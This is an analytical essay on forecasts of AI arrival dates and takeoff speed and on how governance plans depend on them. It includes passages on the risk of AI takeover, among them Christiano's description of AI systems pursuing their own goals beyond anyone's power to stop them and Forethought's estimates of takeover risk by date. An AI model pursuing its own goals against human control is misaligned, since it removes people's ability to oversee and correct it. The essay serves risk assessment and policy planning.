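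Some public forecasts can't be scored. The *State of AI Report*, which the investor Nathan Benaich publishes each autumn, ended its 2026 predictions with "AGI 2027" and did not define the term. Lee points out that the report is otherwise unusually careful about checking its past predictions. Of its ten predictions from the year before, it counted two as right, five as partly right and three as wrong.

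### Forecasts of takeoff speed

Far fewer people have forecast takeoff speed than arrival dates. Grace and colleagues asked their respondents about the argument that, if AI did nearly all research and development, the feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times as fast within five years. The median respondent gave this argument about an even chance of being broadly right, but saw only a 20 per cent chance that global technological progress would speed up dramatically within two years of HLMI, and a 10 per cent chance that AI would be vastly better than people at every profession by then. The median estimates for within thirty years of HLMI were 80 and 60 per cent.

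Between 2016 and 2023, the forecast date for HLMI moved 14 years earlier, but only the last of the median answers about takeoff changed, rising from 50 to 60 per cent. Researchers had apparently learned something from events about when advanced AI would arrive, but almost nothing about how fast it would advance afterwards.

People who study takeoff closely tend to expect a faster one. In December 2025 Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project gave a 30 per cent chance that AI would go from an automated coder to superintelligence in under a year, and a 60 per cent chance that it would take under three. An automated coder comes well before HLMI, so his forecast would be more aggressive than the survey's even if the percentages were the same.

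Experts' views also seem to vary with where they work. In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) found that the academics among their 25 interviewees were more sceptical of explosive growth than the researchers at leading companies. Yet 20 of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, a judgement that does not require thinking an explosion likely.

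In a METR pilot study, summarised in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, forecasters estimated the chance that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median was 20 per cent among experts in AI forecasting and 8 per cent among superforecasters. The median rose to 18 per cent, presumably for the superforecasters, on the assumption that AI came to outperform human researchers on month-long projects.

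The time horizon gives a rough idea of how close that threefold speed-up is. At the old doubling time of seven months, the time horizon doubled a little over ten times in six years. At the 3.6 months that METR's November chart implies, ten doublings would take about three years. On this measure, AI is much of the way to a speed-up that superforecasters thought had one chance in twelve, though METR's forecasters may have had a different measure in mind.

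### How the AI Futures Project builds a forecast

Surveys seldom show why people believe what they do. The AI Futures Project publishes its model, the values its forecasters put into it and the adjustments they make afterwards, so its forecasts are easier to examine. The current model dates from December 2025 and has three stages.

In the first stage, AI takes over coding. The model extrapolates METR's time horizon to a length that the forecasters think would be enough for an automated coder. It then adjusts for slower growth in compute and staff, for AI speeding up research, and for the possibility that each doubling of the horizon is easier than the last.

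The second stage runs from the automated coder to the superhuman AI researcher, and it depends on research taste, the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments. Automated coding lets a company run experiments faster, but the company soon runs short of compute, so further gains have to come from choosing better experiments. This stage is short if AI already has good taste when it masters coding, or if its taste improves quickly.

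In the third stage, AI does all the research, and an intelligence explosion may follow. If AI's research taste improves faster than good ideas run out, each doubling of capability takes less time than the last, even with no extra chips. This resembles Davidson and Houlden's condition that r must exceed 1, but their model relies on more efficient software, while this one relies mainly on better researchers. The forecasters run the model many times with different inputs. In some runs, AI goes from superhuman researcher to superintelligence within months. In others, the acceleration fades until the company gets more compute.

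A simplified version of the first stage shows how much depends on guesses. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had an 80 per cent horizon of about one hour. Suppose an automated coder needs an 80 per cent horizon of one working year, or 2,000 hours. That is 11 doublings away.

| Assumption | Time needed | Automated coder arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 5.5 months, three working years required | 69 months | November 2031 |
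| Doubling every 4 months, one working year required | 44 months | October 2029 |
| The same, but each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the last | 27 months | May 2028 |

The first two rows use Daniel Kokotajlo's inputs from before and after the spring of 2026. The third adds an illustrative speed-up and gives a date close to his forecast at the time. METR can measure the recent doubling time reasonably well, but nobody can yet measure how it will change at horizons of months or years, and the assumption about that change moves the date by nearly a year and a half.

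In August 2026 the project began to give more weight to another anchor, which starts from the uplift that AI gives programmers and assumes that their extra output (uplift minus 1) grows exponentially. Kokotajlo put present uplift at 2, guessed that the extra output doubles every five months, and thought an automated coder would mean an uplift of about 20. Extra output would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. If present uplift is only 1.5, the date is five months later, but if the extra output takes ten months to double, the wait is three and a half years. The dispute over how much Anthropic's staff gain from AI therefore matters less here than the doubling time.

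The project's third anchor is AI companies' revenue. Kokotajlo was struck that he got much the same date from all three. But he supplied the guesses for all of them, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if three different people had made the estimates.

### Five forecasts in twenty months

The project's forecasts have moved both earlier and later. The table shows those of the project's two longest-serving forecasters. In April 2025 their milestone was the superhuman coder, which is slightly more demanding than the automated coder they used from December 2025.

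| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025, with *AI 2027* | 2027 or 2028, from the model | 2030 | |
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | 2032 | A new model, with less help from AI before full automation |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | Faster time-horizon trend, stronger coding agents |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | New anchors and evidence on uplift |
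| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher probable in 2027 | The same joint forecast | |

The forecasters moved to later dates in December 2025 mainly because they had rebuilt their model. They decided that the old one exaggerated how much AI would speed up research before it could do all the coding, and wrote that this changed their view more than any new evidence did. The first model had given Lifland a date of December 2028 for the superhuman coder, but he published 2030 to allow for mistakes he hadn't found. He similarly moved the new model's date from late 2030 to 2032.

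The forecasters made their spring revision mostly because of new data. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains that METR's revised task suite showed a faster trend and that new models, including Opus 4.6, had followed it. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Anthropic's coding agent had also reached annualised revenue of more than $2.5 billion nine months after its release. The forecasters gave a little weight to company researchers who continued to insist that automated research was close.

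Kokotajlo also lowered the horizon he thought an automated coder would need, from three working years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. In the simplified calculation above, that change alone accounts for six to nine months. The change may well be right, but he based it on his experience of using a product rather than on a measurement, and another forecaster could have tried the same model and kept the original figure.

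The November forecast is a bigger change than it looks, because a superhuman AI researcher must also meet the standard for an automated coder. Anyone who thinks such a researcher will probably arrive in 2027 must also think an automated coder will probably arrive by then. Three months earlier, Lifland's median for the automated coder had been January 2030. The same month, METR reported faster progress on its time-horizon chart and on Anthropic's index, the kind of evidence that had led the forecasters to revise their dates in the spring. Like the August forecasts, the November one assumes no deliberate slowdown, so it isn't directly comparable with those made before August.

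A sceptic might say that a group that moves its date by years every few months doesn't know the answer, and the forecasters would mostly agree. They say that only some of the model's inputs rest on data and that the others are intuitive guesses. Lifland's 80 per cent interval in December 2025 ran from mid-2027 to 2085, and every later median falls inside it. Plans made for that whole range would have needed little change since, but an official who had planned for 2032 would have had to start again.

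Other objections concern the model's structure. Nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite horizon does, and the forecasters conceded this when they changed anchors. Ramez Naam has presented evidence that agents are far less reliable on real research tasks than on benchmarks, and if that gap keeps widening, the forecast date should be later. Until August, the model also left out the months a company needs to retrain its AI with each new algorithm, which made very fast takeoffs look too likely. One of the forecasters publicly wondered what similar factors they might have missed.

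### Christiano's warning

Around the time of *Superintelligence*, Paul Christiano argued that progress would be gradual, and for years he gave fairly late dates. The Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover* records an earlier forecast of 15 per cent by 2030 and 40 per cent by 2040. On 9 November 2026 he opened the Hinton Lectures in Toronto by saying that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". By a takeover he means AI systems pursuing their own goals and deciding what happens on Earth, with nobody, including the president of the United States, able to stop them.

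In the lecture text published in 80,000 Hours' *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), Christiano said he had no quantitative model and no comparable past events to go by, so any number would be a subjective opinion. He thought the odds of an AI takeover would be roughly even if companies built AI as fast and as easily as they could. He hoped the true probability was much lower, because companies won't go that fast. He saw meaningful risk even in the next six to twelve months, but said much of the risk is more than three years away.

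In September, according to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026), he put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4 per cent within one year and 15 per cent within three. A government that began setting up a regulator in January 2027 and took five years to do so would face that entire three-year risk before the regulator opened. Even if his 15 per cent estimate is three times too high, few governments knowingly accept a 5 per cent risk of that kind.

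Christiano bases his argument about timing largely on AI's progress in mathematics. He said that AI had advanced more in mathematics in October 2026 than in the previous decade, and asked what would happen if the same occurred in machine learning. According to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), he acknowledged that machine learning is messier and depends more on compute, but said that AI companies are working much harder to automate it. He also cited a benchmark of freelance projects that take people about ten hours, on which AI's success rate had risen from under 2 per cent to about 40 per cent in a year. In the two months before the lecture, he had raised the probability he gave to continued acceleration from 50 per cent to about two-thirds.

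The comparison with mathematics is suggestive but loose. A computer can check a proof, and a mathematician needs few chips to try an idea, while testing a new training method may take a large and expensive experiment. Still, AI's rapid gains in mathematics show that an ability can go from modest to extraordinary before most institutions notice.

Geoffrey Hinton, who had been warning that AI might surpass people within ten years, found Christiano's dates "terrifying", according to Freedom Bunker's *That's Terrifying* (2026). Others had rejected this kind of estimate before the lectures. In September Jensen Huang, the former head of the chipmaker Nvidia, called Hinton's figure of a 10 per cent risk "not grounded on science". That is true in the sense that no experiment produces such a number, but the same is true of a figure of zero. Infobae also relays the technology site Gizmodo's comment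 that some AI safety organisations raise money and benefit from urgency, though Gizmodo thought it cynical to consider nothing else.

Forecasters disagree more substantially about what AI still lacks. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten, lists several things that could delay AGI well beyond his median of 2034. AI might improve more slowly near the top of the human range, where there is less to learn from. It might need a better kind of memory than the notes it now keeps for itself. Compute could also run short around 2028 and slow research more than he expects. Self-improvement is one of the things he is least sure about, since it could stall for lack of compute or become extremely rapid, and he doubts that anyone else knows which will happen.

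The psychologist Gary Marcus has long rejected near-term dates for advanced AI. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, he calls such projections widely off the mark and argues that they did harm by advertising AI companies' products and making governments want them. He may be right about the advertising, but that doesn't show that the dates are wrong, and his own forecasts have fared somewhat poorly lately.

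### Who was wrong, and by how much

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts underestimated it by less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Todd includes his own forecasts, several of which he made on the LEAP panel in August 2025.

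| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath, end of 2026 | 32 per cent (Todd, higher than most) | 94 per cent by September 2026 |
| Best score on the coding test LiveCodeBench Pro, end of 2026 | 23 per cent (Todd, well above average) | 53 per cent by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80 per cent horizon, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters), 6 hours (Todd) | Reached 3 hours in April 2026 |
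| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | 4 per cent (most forecasters) | 5.7 per cent |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of the largest AI company, September 2026 | $38 billion (*AI 2027*) | About $65 billion |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (AI authors, December 2024) | September 2026 |
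| Large effects on GDP and employment by now | None (most forecasters) | None |

The worst forecasting error was in mathematics. Respondents to the December 2024 survey expected AI to need about three decades to solve something like a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven problems that each carry a million-dollar reward. AI did so in less than two years. Todd, who expected faster progress than most, had given it a 7 per cent chance of happening by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few who predicted it, and Marcus had called his forecast "pure fantasy".

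Todd attributes most of his errors to forecasts he set halfway between the old trend and the faster one that began in 2024. He often did this because nobody knew in early 2025 whether the faster trend would last, and it did. He also misread benchmark scores near the bottom of the scale, where going from 2 to 4 per cent can take as much improvement as going from 10 to 20.

If other forecasters made the same choice about the trend, the misses in the table are less independent than they look. Someone who misjudges one trend will get ten questions that depend on it wrong for the same reason. The table is good evidence that most people underestimated the pace after 2024, but much weaker evidence that they always underestimate AI.

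The timing also favors Todd's thesis, because he was writing in October 2026 about several questions that run to the end of December. A forecast that was too low can be proven wrong as soon as AI passes it, but one that was too high can't be proven wrong until the year is over. His own guess of $225 billion in revenue for the leading companies may still prove too high.

Over longer periods the record is more mixed. Grace and colleagues found that, of the 18 tasks also covered in the 2016 survey, researchers had moved 15 to later dates and three to earlier ones. The AI Futures forecasters think early estimates based on the computing power of the human brain have held up surprisingly well. But the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted in 1988 that AGI would come in 2010, and later changed this to 2040. Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg predicted in about 2000 that AGI would come in the late 2020s, and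 they may still prove right.

*AI 2027* has held up well for such a detailed scenario. Its creators estimated in April 2026 that events were moving about 65 per cent as fast as the scenario described, and raised this to between 70 and 90 per cent in August. They underestimated revenue and overestimated how much AI would speed up research inside the companies, and the second error matters more for takeoff.

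### From benchmark scores to dates

A forecaster with a good record on benchmarks still has to guess which score corresponds to AGI. Revenue forecasts have the same problem. The AI Futures Project extended the growth of leading AI companies' revenue, which was then about $20 billion and rising 4.1-fold a year. On that trend, revenue would reach $100 trillion, roughly the size of the world economy, at the end of 2031. The forecasters recognised that this was partly silly, because every earlier industry that grew so fast has levelled off. Someone could predict next year's revenue to within a few per cent and still have no idea when growth will level off.

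Success on one kind of question may not carry over to a related one. In *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, Hanania separates the prediction that AI will improve very fast from the prediction that it will transform the world. He thinks the first has clearly come true, which makes it more puzzling that growth and job losses have not followed. Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected no large economic effects by now. Superforecasters did worst on AI's capabilities but have not yet been wrong about its economic effects.

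Todd's rule of thumb is that whatever company leaders said would happen in six months took between six and eighteen. If longer forecasts stretched in the same proportion, a claim in December 2025 that AGI would arrive at the end of 2027 would mean that it would arrive between the end of 2027 and the end of 2031. Nobody has tested the rule over such a long period, and delays in launching a product may have little in common with delays in inventing something. But the range is a more useful starting point for an official than believing the claim or ignoring it.

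For capability milestones, the record justifies moving the slower forecasts earlier. LEAP's median of 2050 comes partly from superforecasters, the group that most underestimated recent progress, and the surveys of AI authors are old and their forecasts have kept moving earlier. How far to move the forecasts is a matter of judgment. AI systems took about a year to reach a level on FrontierMath that Todd had expected to take more than four, but one benchmark is not enough reason to shorten every AI forecast by the same factor.

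The record of past forecasts gives little basis for correcting forecasts of takeoff speed. None of the questions in Todd's comparison tests whether AI research keeps accelerating once AI does nearly all of it, because no company has reached that point. People who were right about the trend in 2025 extended an existing trend, but forecasting takeoff requires predicting how that trend will change under conditions nobody has observed. Kokotajlo, whose predicted dates have held up better than most, wrote in December 2025 that he didn't trust his group's model very much on timelines and trusted it even less on takeoff speed.

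## How the best plan depends on timing and speed

Some governance work is useful no matter when advanced AI arrives or how fast it then improves. Other work, such as training staff or negotiating a treaty, is useful only for some arrival dates and speeds.

### What a slower takeoff makes possible

In a 2014 note for the Future of Humanity Institute, Cotton-Barratt and Ord asked which takeoff speed would be better, rather than which was more likely. They gave three reasons to prefer a slow takeoff, lasting years or decades. Safety researchers would have a much clearer idea of the threat, which could make their work several times more valuable. Concern would spread through society and might lead to hundreds of times as much safety work as before. And there would probably be several powerful developers, because the first would license its system to others and rivals would have time to catch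 up.

More time also lets developers correct mistakes. Suppose it takes three months to find a flaw in a model, fix it and test the result. A company could do this 16 times in a four-year takeoff, each time on a slightly more capable model, but only twice in a six-month one. Hiring more testers would help only partly, because they can't test a model before it is built.

Speed also affects how much a lead matters. If AI progress becomes ten times as fast, a company six months ahead of its rival will be ahead by five years of progress at today's pace, which may be enough to dominate everyone else. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* warns that this could severely weaken checks on power within and between countries and companies. A slow takeoff makes such dominance less likely but doesn't rule it out. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic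 advantage*, argues from historical cases that a leader can win decisively without any sudden jump, though he calls this at best one argument among many.

It is less clear that a slow takeoff would bring useful warnings. *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes* suggests that a serious but limited accident could lead people to treat AI like nuclear power, with extensive safety measures. The essay finds it more plausible that, after years of living with capable AI without a catastrophe, people would dismiss fears about AI as alarmist. By then they might also depend on AI too much to give it up.

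The essay compares this with two earlier scares. Before going ahead, scientists checked whether a nuclear bomb might ignite the atmosphere and whether experiments at the CERN particle physics laboratory could cause a disaster. Both cases had one obvious moment of danger, as a fast takeoff might. In a slow takeoff, researchers might take many small steps, none of which looks reckless, without ever adding up the risk. If each of 20 new models had an independent 2 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk would be 33 per cent.

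The essay still argues that a slow takeoff is safer on the whole if competent institutions exist to take advantage of it. That seems right, and it means some of the benefit depends on preparing beforehand. For example, a government that has no inspectors when a four-year takeoff starts may spend most of those years hiring them.

Cotton-Barratt and Ord drew two practical conclusions that can conflict. They thought safety researchers should mostly prepare for a fast takeoff, because little other work would get done in that case and each extra piece would matter more. They also thought anyone able to influence the speed of takeoff should try to slow it. Their example is AI modelled closely on the brain. It would be hard to understand and control, which would be especially bad in a fast takeoff. But being hard to understand may also make it worse at improving itself, which would make a fast takeoff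 less likely. A researcher who assumed a fast takeoff would miss this advantage.

Early safety work may also not fit the systems that arrive. In a slow takeoff, AI could change so much that today's methods become obsolete, but researchers would have time to develop new ones. In a fast takeoff, they would have to rely on the methods they already had, suitable or not. *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes* argues against neglecting slow takeoffs, and suggests that foundational research would survive the changes better than particular organisations or policies.

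### What changes with the date

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) compares three dates by which AI might do all AI research. The last row of the table is a rough calculation that assumes the money and people available for AI safety grow by 20 per cent a year. That rate is within the 10 to 25 per cent range that Forethought gives for the past growth of effective altruism, a movement that supports much of this work.

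| | End of 2027 | End of 2035 | End of 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who leads | Very likely one of today's leading American companies | Probably the United States, but perhaps a new company, a government project or China | The United States or China, about equally likely |
| Institutions | Much like today's, with no binding international agreements on transformative AI | Nearly a decade of experience with AI at least as good as today's | Long used to AI throughout the economy |
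| Takeoff | Probably fast, mainly through better software | Probably slower | Probably slower still |
| Safety resources | 1.2 times today's | 5 times | 32 times |

A regulator that takes five years to set up, starting in January 2027, would not be ready by the first date. It would have nearly four years of practice before the second and nearly fourteen before the third. A treaty that took eight years to negotiate and ratify would also come too late for the first date and would be only just in time for the second.

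Forethought gives other examples. Teaching high-school students about AI risk is worth much less if AI research is fully automated in 2027, because the students won't have started their careers by then. Supporting a candidate for a junior political office makes more sense if the candidate has time to rise to a senior one. Building up AI safety research in China makes more sense if automation comes later, because the work takes a long time and China is more likely to be in the lead by then. Detailed plans for using today's safety techniques are most valuable if automation comes in 2027.

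Toby Ord argues for slow investments in *Broad Timelines* (Forethought, March 2026). He points out that by 2035 the American presidency will have changed hands at least once, a financial crash may have ruined today's leading AI companies, and export controls may have pushed China into building its own strong chip industry. Unemployment caused by AI could also have changed what voters will accept. He therefore advises people not to tie their plans too closely to today's companies and officials, or to say things that will discredit them if AI arrives late.

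Ord thinks a book takes about five years to have a real effect, and he puts the chance of transformative AI within that time at about one in five. The risk of being too late therefore reduces the expected value of writing one by only about a fifth. On Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast from earlier in 2026, which Ord quotes, that value would fall by more than half. Even then, a book that would do three times as much good as the best quick project would still be worth writing, if an hour's work counts equally in every future. Ord guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it remains the best about half the time after allowing for AI.

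He supports this with the example of Giving What We Can, which he co-founded in 2009 to encourage people to donate to effective charities. More than 10,000 people have since joined. It is a good example of compounding growth, but he chose it knowing that it had succeeded, and many new organisations never grow much.

The case for slow investments was also stronger when Ord first made it. In a 2014 essay on the timing of work to reduce existential risk, he suggested that an hour spent recruiting people could produce a hundred hours of work later, but that specific research might be worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later, because researchers could easily choose the wrong problem. He then expected most of the risk from AI to be 25 to 35 years away. Resources growing by 20 per cent a year would have increased about 114-fold between 2014 and 2040, the date he took from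 a survey. Between now and 2038, his current median, they would grow only ninefold.

### Why an unlikely early date may deserve more work

A planner also has to consider leverage, which is how much a unit of effort changes the outcome if a particular future happens. A future half as likely as another deserves equal attention if work aimed at it has twice the leverage.

Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, gave a formal argument for working on early AI. He assumed that each doubling of the total work on a problem adds about the same amount to the chance of solving it. An extra researcher therefore matters ten times as much on a problem that will get a tenth of the work. If AI comes early, people will have had fewer years to work on its safety, so

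value of work on early AI ÷ value of work on late AI = (P(early) ÷ P(late)) × (relevance to early AI ÷ relevance to late AI) × (total work if late ÷ total work if early)

Researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute guessed each ratio. Their median guesses were that AI was 0.22 times as likely to arrive within 20 years as in the following 50, that current work would be 1.5 times as relevant if AI came early, and that safety would receive ten times as much work if AI came late. The last two ratios multiply to 15, which is the leverage of work on early AI before accounting for probability. Multiplying by 0.22 gives 3.3, so by these guesses work on early AI was about three times as valuable as work on late AI, even though early AI was less likely.

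Cotton-Barratt's second model assumes that today's work attracts more people, who then attract others. Late AI leaves more time for this growth, and with the same researchers' guesses as inputs, work on late AI came out about one and a half times as valuable. He thought the truth was probably between the two models. The inputs are also very uncertain. Guesses for the ratio of total work ranged from 1.4 to 30, and at 1.4, work on late AI would be about twice as valuable even in the first model.

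A commenter on Ord's essay similarly argues that, in 2026, most people should still focus on short timelines. If AI comes soon, fewer people will have had a chance to help, and it is easier to plan for a world that has changed less. Short timelines are also riskier, so there is more risk to reduce, and a close deadline may keep people practical. Nor does the commenter think an early date is especially unlikely, giving a 25 per cent chance that AI will do all AI research within two and a half years and a 50 per cent chance within five.

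The commenter also expects that work aimed at short timelines is more likely to be useful if AI arrives late than work aimed at long timelines is if AI arrives early. This is probably true of testing methods and security measures. A related argument is that people can put off work on long timelines until it is clear that AI isn't arriving soon. But this fails for work that takes many years because its steps must follow one another. If building a research field takes fifteen years, a field started in 2032 won't be ready until 2047.

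### Forethought's reply

Forethought accepts that short timelines are more neglected and carry a higher risk of AI takeover, but denies that this settles the matter.

Its reply on neglect is that people working on AI safety will have more money, more researchers and a better understanding of the problem if they have longer to prepare. A slower takeoff might also let them use large numbers of human-level AI systems as researchers while people can still control them. Extra time matters especially to funders, who would struggle to spend tens of billions of dollars usefully by the end of 2027 because new projects need time to hire and train staff. But other donors and governments will also be spending more by 2035, and will probably have already funded many of the best opportunities. AI safety researchers may also have less influence by then, since many work at or with today's leading companies.

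The argument from risk leaves out how good the future would be if people prevented an AI takeover. Forethought worries that a very fast takeoff in 2027 could allow a handful of people to seize power, while a later one is more likely to happen under an authoritarian government. Two of its researchers estimated the chances that the world avoids extreme concentration of power and other catastrophes, that people with good enough values have influence, and that those people don't go badly wrong later. Multiplying these chances gives a rough value for a future without AI takeover, on a scale where 1 is close to the best possible.

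| AI does all AI research by | First researcher | Second researcher |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2027 | 0.21 | 0.044 |
| End of 2035 | 0.27 | 0.068 |
| End of 2045 | 0.14 | 0.043 |

On these figures, preventing a takeover is worth about 1.3 to 1.5 times as much in 2035 as in 2027. Someone who could reduce the risk by one percentage point in 2035 should therefore focus on 2027 only if they could reduce it by more than about 1.3 to 1.5 points in that year. Forethought thinks that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately probably meet this condition, and that funders should aim closer to 2035.

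The researchers say that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could have put 2027 first. The first researcher's 2045 figure also seems to contain a small error, since the published chances multiply to 0.16. The low value for 2045 comes mainly from assuming that China is more likely to dominate by then and that, if it does, there is about a 50 per cent chance of extreme concentration of power. A less pessimistic assumption would raise the value of the later date. Whatever the exact estimates, reducing the risk of takeover matters more when the future it protects is better.

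Forethought separately considers work to improve a future without AI takeover, such as preventing coups that use AI and helping the public reason well. This work helps only if people avoid a takeover, which Forethought considers more likely on longer timelines, so it tentatively recommends aiming such work at dates like 2045. Ord's commenter finds this the most appealing counterargument to a focus on short timelines, but doesn't currently accept that a large share of effort should go to such work or that it has more leverage on long timelines. The commenter is very uncertain about both points. People therefore disagree about dates partly because they disagree about which problem matters most.

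### A choice between two projects

Suppose a government can afford one of two projects. Project A, a set of emergency powers, yields 10 units of benefit whenever AI transforms the world. Project B, a full regulator with trained staff, yields 25 units, but only if transformation comes after six years. If p is the chance that it comes sooner, the expected benefits are

A = 10

B = 25 × (1 − p)

The slow project is better when the chance that the regulator will be too late is below 60 per cent. The government should therefore choose it even if it thinks that chance is 55 per cent.

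Now suppose that work counts double if transformation comes early, because fewer other safeguards will exist. A then yields 20 in the early futures and 10 in the others:

A = 20p + 10 × (1 − p)

B still yields nothing in the early futures, so it is now better than A only when p is below about 0.43. A government that puts p at 0.5 should switch from B to A, even though its forecast hasn't changed.

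Choosing B instead of A gains 15 units if transformation comes late. If it comes early, that choice loses 10 units multiplied by the leverage of early futures. Doubling the leverage therefore affects the choice exactly as much as doubling the odds of early arrival.

| Value of work in early futures compared with late ones | B is better if the chance of early arrival is below |
|---|---|
| Half | 75 per cent |
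| Equal | 60 per cent |
| Double | 43 per cent |
| Triple | 33 per cent |
| 15 times | 9 per cent |

Forethought's figures would change the "double" row. If protecting the future is worth 1.3 to 1.5 times as much when AI comes late, a twofold advantage for early work shrinks to between 1.3 and 1.6. The switch then comes at roughly 50 per cent instead of 43 per cent.

Forecasts from earlier in 2026 fall on different sides of these lines. Kokotajlo's gave about a 63 per cent chance of arrival by January 2033. Scott Alexander's implies about 43 per cent by the end of 2032, if the probability is spread evenly over time, and Ord's implies about 27 per cent. If work counts equally in every future, Kokotajlo should choose A and the other two should choose B. If it counts double in early futures, Alexander should be indifferent. With Cotton-Barratt's leverage of 15, all three should choose A. The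 forecasts use different milestones, and transformation could come well after AI reaches the abilities Kokotajlo and Alexander have in mind, which would favour B. Even so, plausible disagreements about leverage can matter as much as the disagreement about dates, and they have been studied far less.

### When a better forecast is worth paying for

Better information helps a planner only if it could change the plan. *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* (Jackson, Johnson and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with an imaginary policy to halve air pollution from transport. The policy is worth its cost if it prevents more than 500 strokes a year, but the paper's model predicts about 375, so the government should reject it. Further research is useful only if it might show that the true figure is above 500, because the government would still reject the policy if the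 figure turned out to be 450 or 200.

The value of perfect information is the expected benefit of choosing after learning the truth, minus the expected benefit of choosing now. Suppose the government in the two-project example thinks transformation has a 50 per cent chance of arriving early, and work counts equally in every future. If it has to choose now, it should choose B, which has an expected benefit of 12.5. If it knew when transformation would come, it would choose A in the early futures and B in the late ones, for an average of 17.5, so perfect information is worth 5 units.

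A real study would provide much less. The table assumes that the study is equally likely to raise or lower the government's estimate.

| Estimate after the study | What the study is worth |
|---|---|
| 40 or 60 per cent | Nothing |
| 30 or 70 per cent | 1.25 units |
| 0 or 100 per cent | 5 units |

The first study could move the forecast by ten points, which forecasters would consider a major revision. But it is worth nothing here, because B is as good as A even at 60 per cent. If work counts double in early futures, the same study is worth half a unit, because the government would start with A and switch to B if the estimate fell to 40 per cent.

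Research on leverage can be just as valuable. Suppose the government keeps its 50 per cent forecast but thinks early work is equally likely to count the same or double. Finding out which is true would be worth 1.25 units, as much as the study that moves the forecast by twenty points.

*CruxBench* (2026) tests how well AI models can propose early questions whose answers would change a forecast about a later event. For example, learning whether AI can invent a new training method by next summer might greatly change a forecast of when AI will do all AI research. Such questions would help governments decide what to monitor, but even a question whose answer would greatly change the forecast doesn't help a planner who would choose the same project whatever the answer.

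Some people who work on AI policy think forecasts of AGI rarely pass this test. *Why AGI timeline research discourse might be overrated*, an essay by a policy researcher at OpenAI, argues that most sensible actions are the same for any reasonable timeline. For instance, companies should assess risks better and coordinate on safety, and governments should hire competent people and start regulating AI. The researcher recalls that colleagues confidently expected large improvements in language and image generation between 2020 and 2022, but that this foresight didn't help them prepare much. *Enough about AI timelines* goes further and argues that a plan affected by every small change in the forecast is probably too fragile to be worth pursuing.

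They are right about small changes and about work that pays off within a year or two, but the argument is weaker for slow or very expensive projects. A commenter on the first essay points out that a technology needing 30 years to take effect loses more than half its value if the median date for AGI is 20 years away. If a very large investment pays off only if AGI comes within ten years, doubling the probability of that could justify spending twice as much. Similarly, a government choosing between emergency powers and a full regulator would reverse its choice if the chance of early arrival rose from 30 to 70 per cent.

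The harm from delay is also a reason not to commission another forecast. Ord warns that uncertainty about timing will probably last until transformative AI is almost here, when only the crudest responses will be possible. In the two-project example, the twenty-point study raises the expected benefit from 12.5 to 13.75 units. But if waiting for the results would reduce the value of both projects by a tenth, the government would do better to start building the regulator now.

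## Planning for several trajectories at once

The choice between emergency powers and a full regulator depended partly on the chance that AI transforms the world within about six years. Kokotajlo and Ord disagree widely about that chance, and nobody can yet show which of them is wrong. An official who has to satisfy people on both sides has no agreed figure to use. This is deep uncertainty, meaning that the parties cannot agree on the probabilities or on the model that would produce them.

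The British Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) uses a stronger definition, in which even the range of possible outcomes is unknown and more data would not resolve the uncertainty. That seems too strong for AI timing, because data that AI companies already hold would narrow the estimates of r considerably. But a government may have to act before it gets that data.

### Two rules for choosing

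One way to choose a policy is to estimate how likely each future is and pick the policy with the highest expected value. Another is to list the plausible futures and pick what planners call a robust policy, one that does acceptably in all of them even if it isn't the best in any.

Suppose a government is considering three policies. A full regulator would take five years to build and suits steady AI progress. Strict licensing could start next year and would forbid companies from training the most capable models without permission. A small testing office would examine new models, collect reports from companies and keep emergency powers ready. The invented figures below give each policy's net benefit compared with doing nothing.

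| Policy | Plateau (30 per cent) | Steady progress (50 per cent) | Explosion (20 per cent) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full regulator | 10 | 40 | −30 | 17 |
| Strict licensing | −20 | 10 | 30 | 5 |
| Small testing office | 5 | 18 | 5 | 11.5 |

The regulator does harm in an explosion because it opens too late and ministers, counting on it, have turned down quicker measures. Licensing does harm in a plateau by keeping useful products off the market to prevent a danger that does not arise.

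Judged by expected value, the government should build the full regulator. If it requires a policy that leaves the country no worse off in any of the three futures, only the testing office qualifies. Choosing the testing office gives up 5.5 units of expected benefit.

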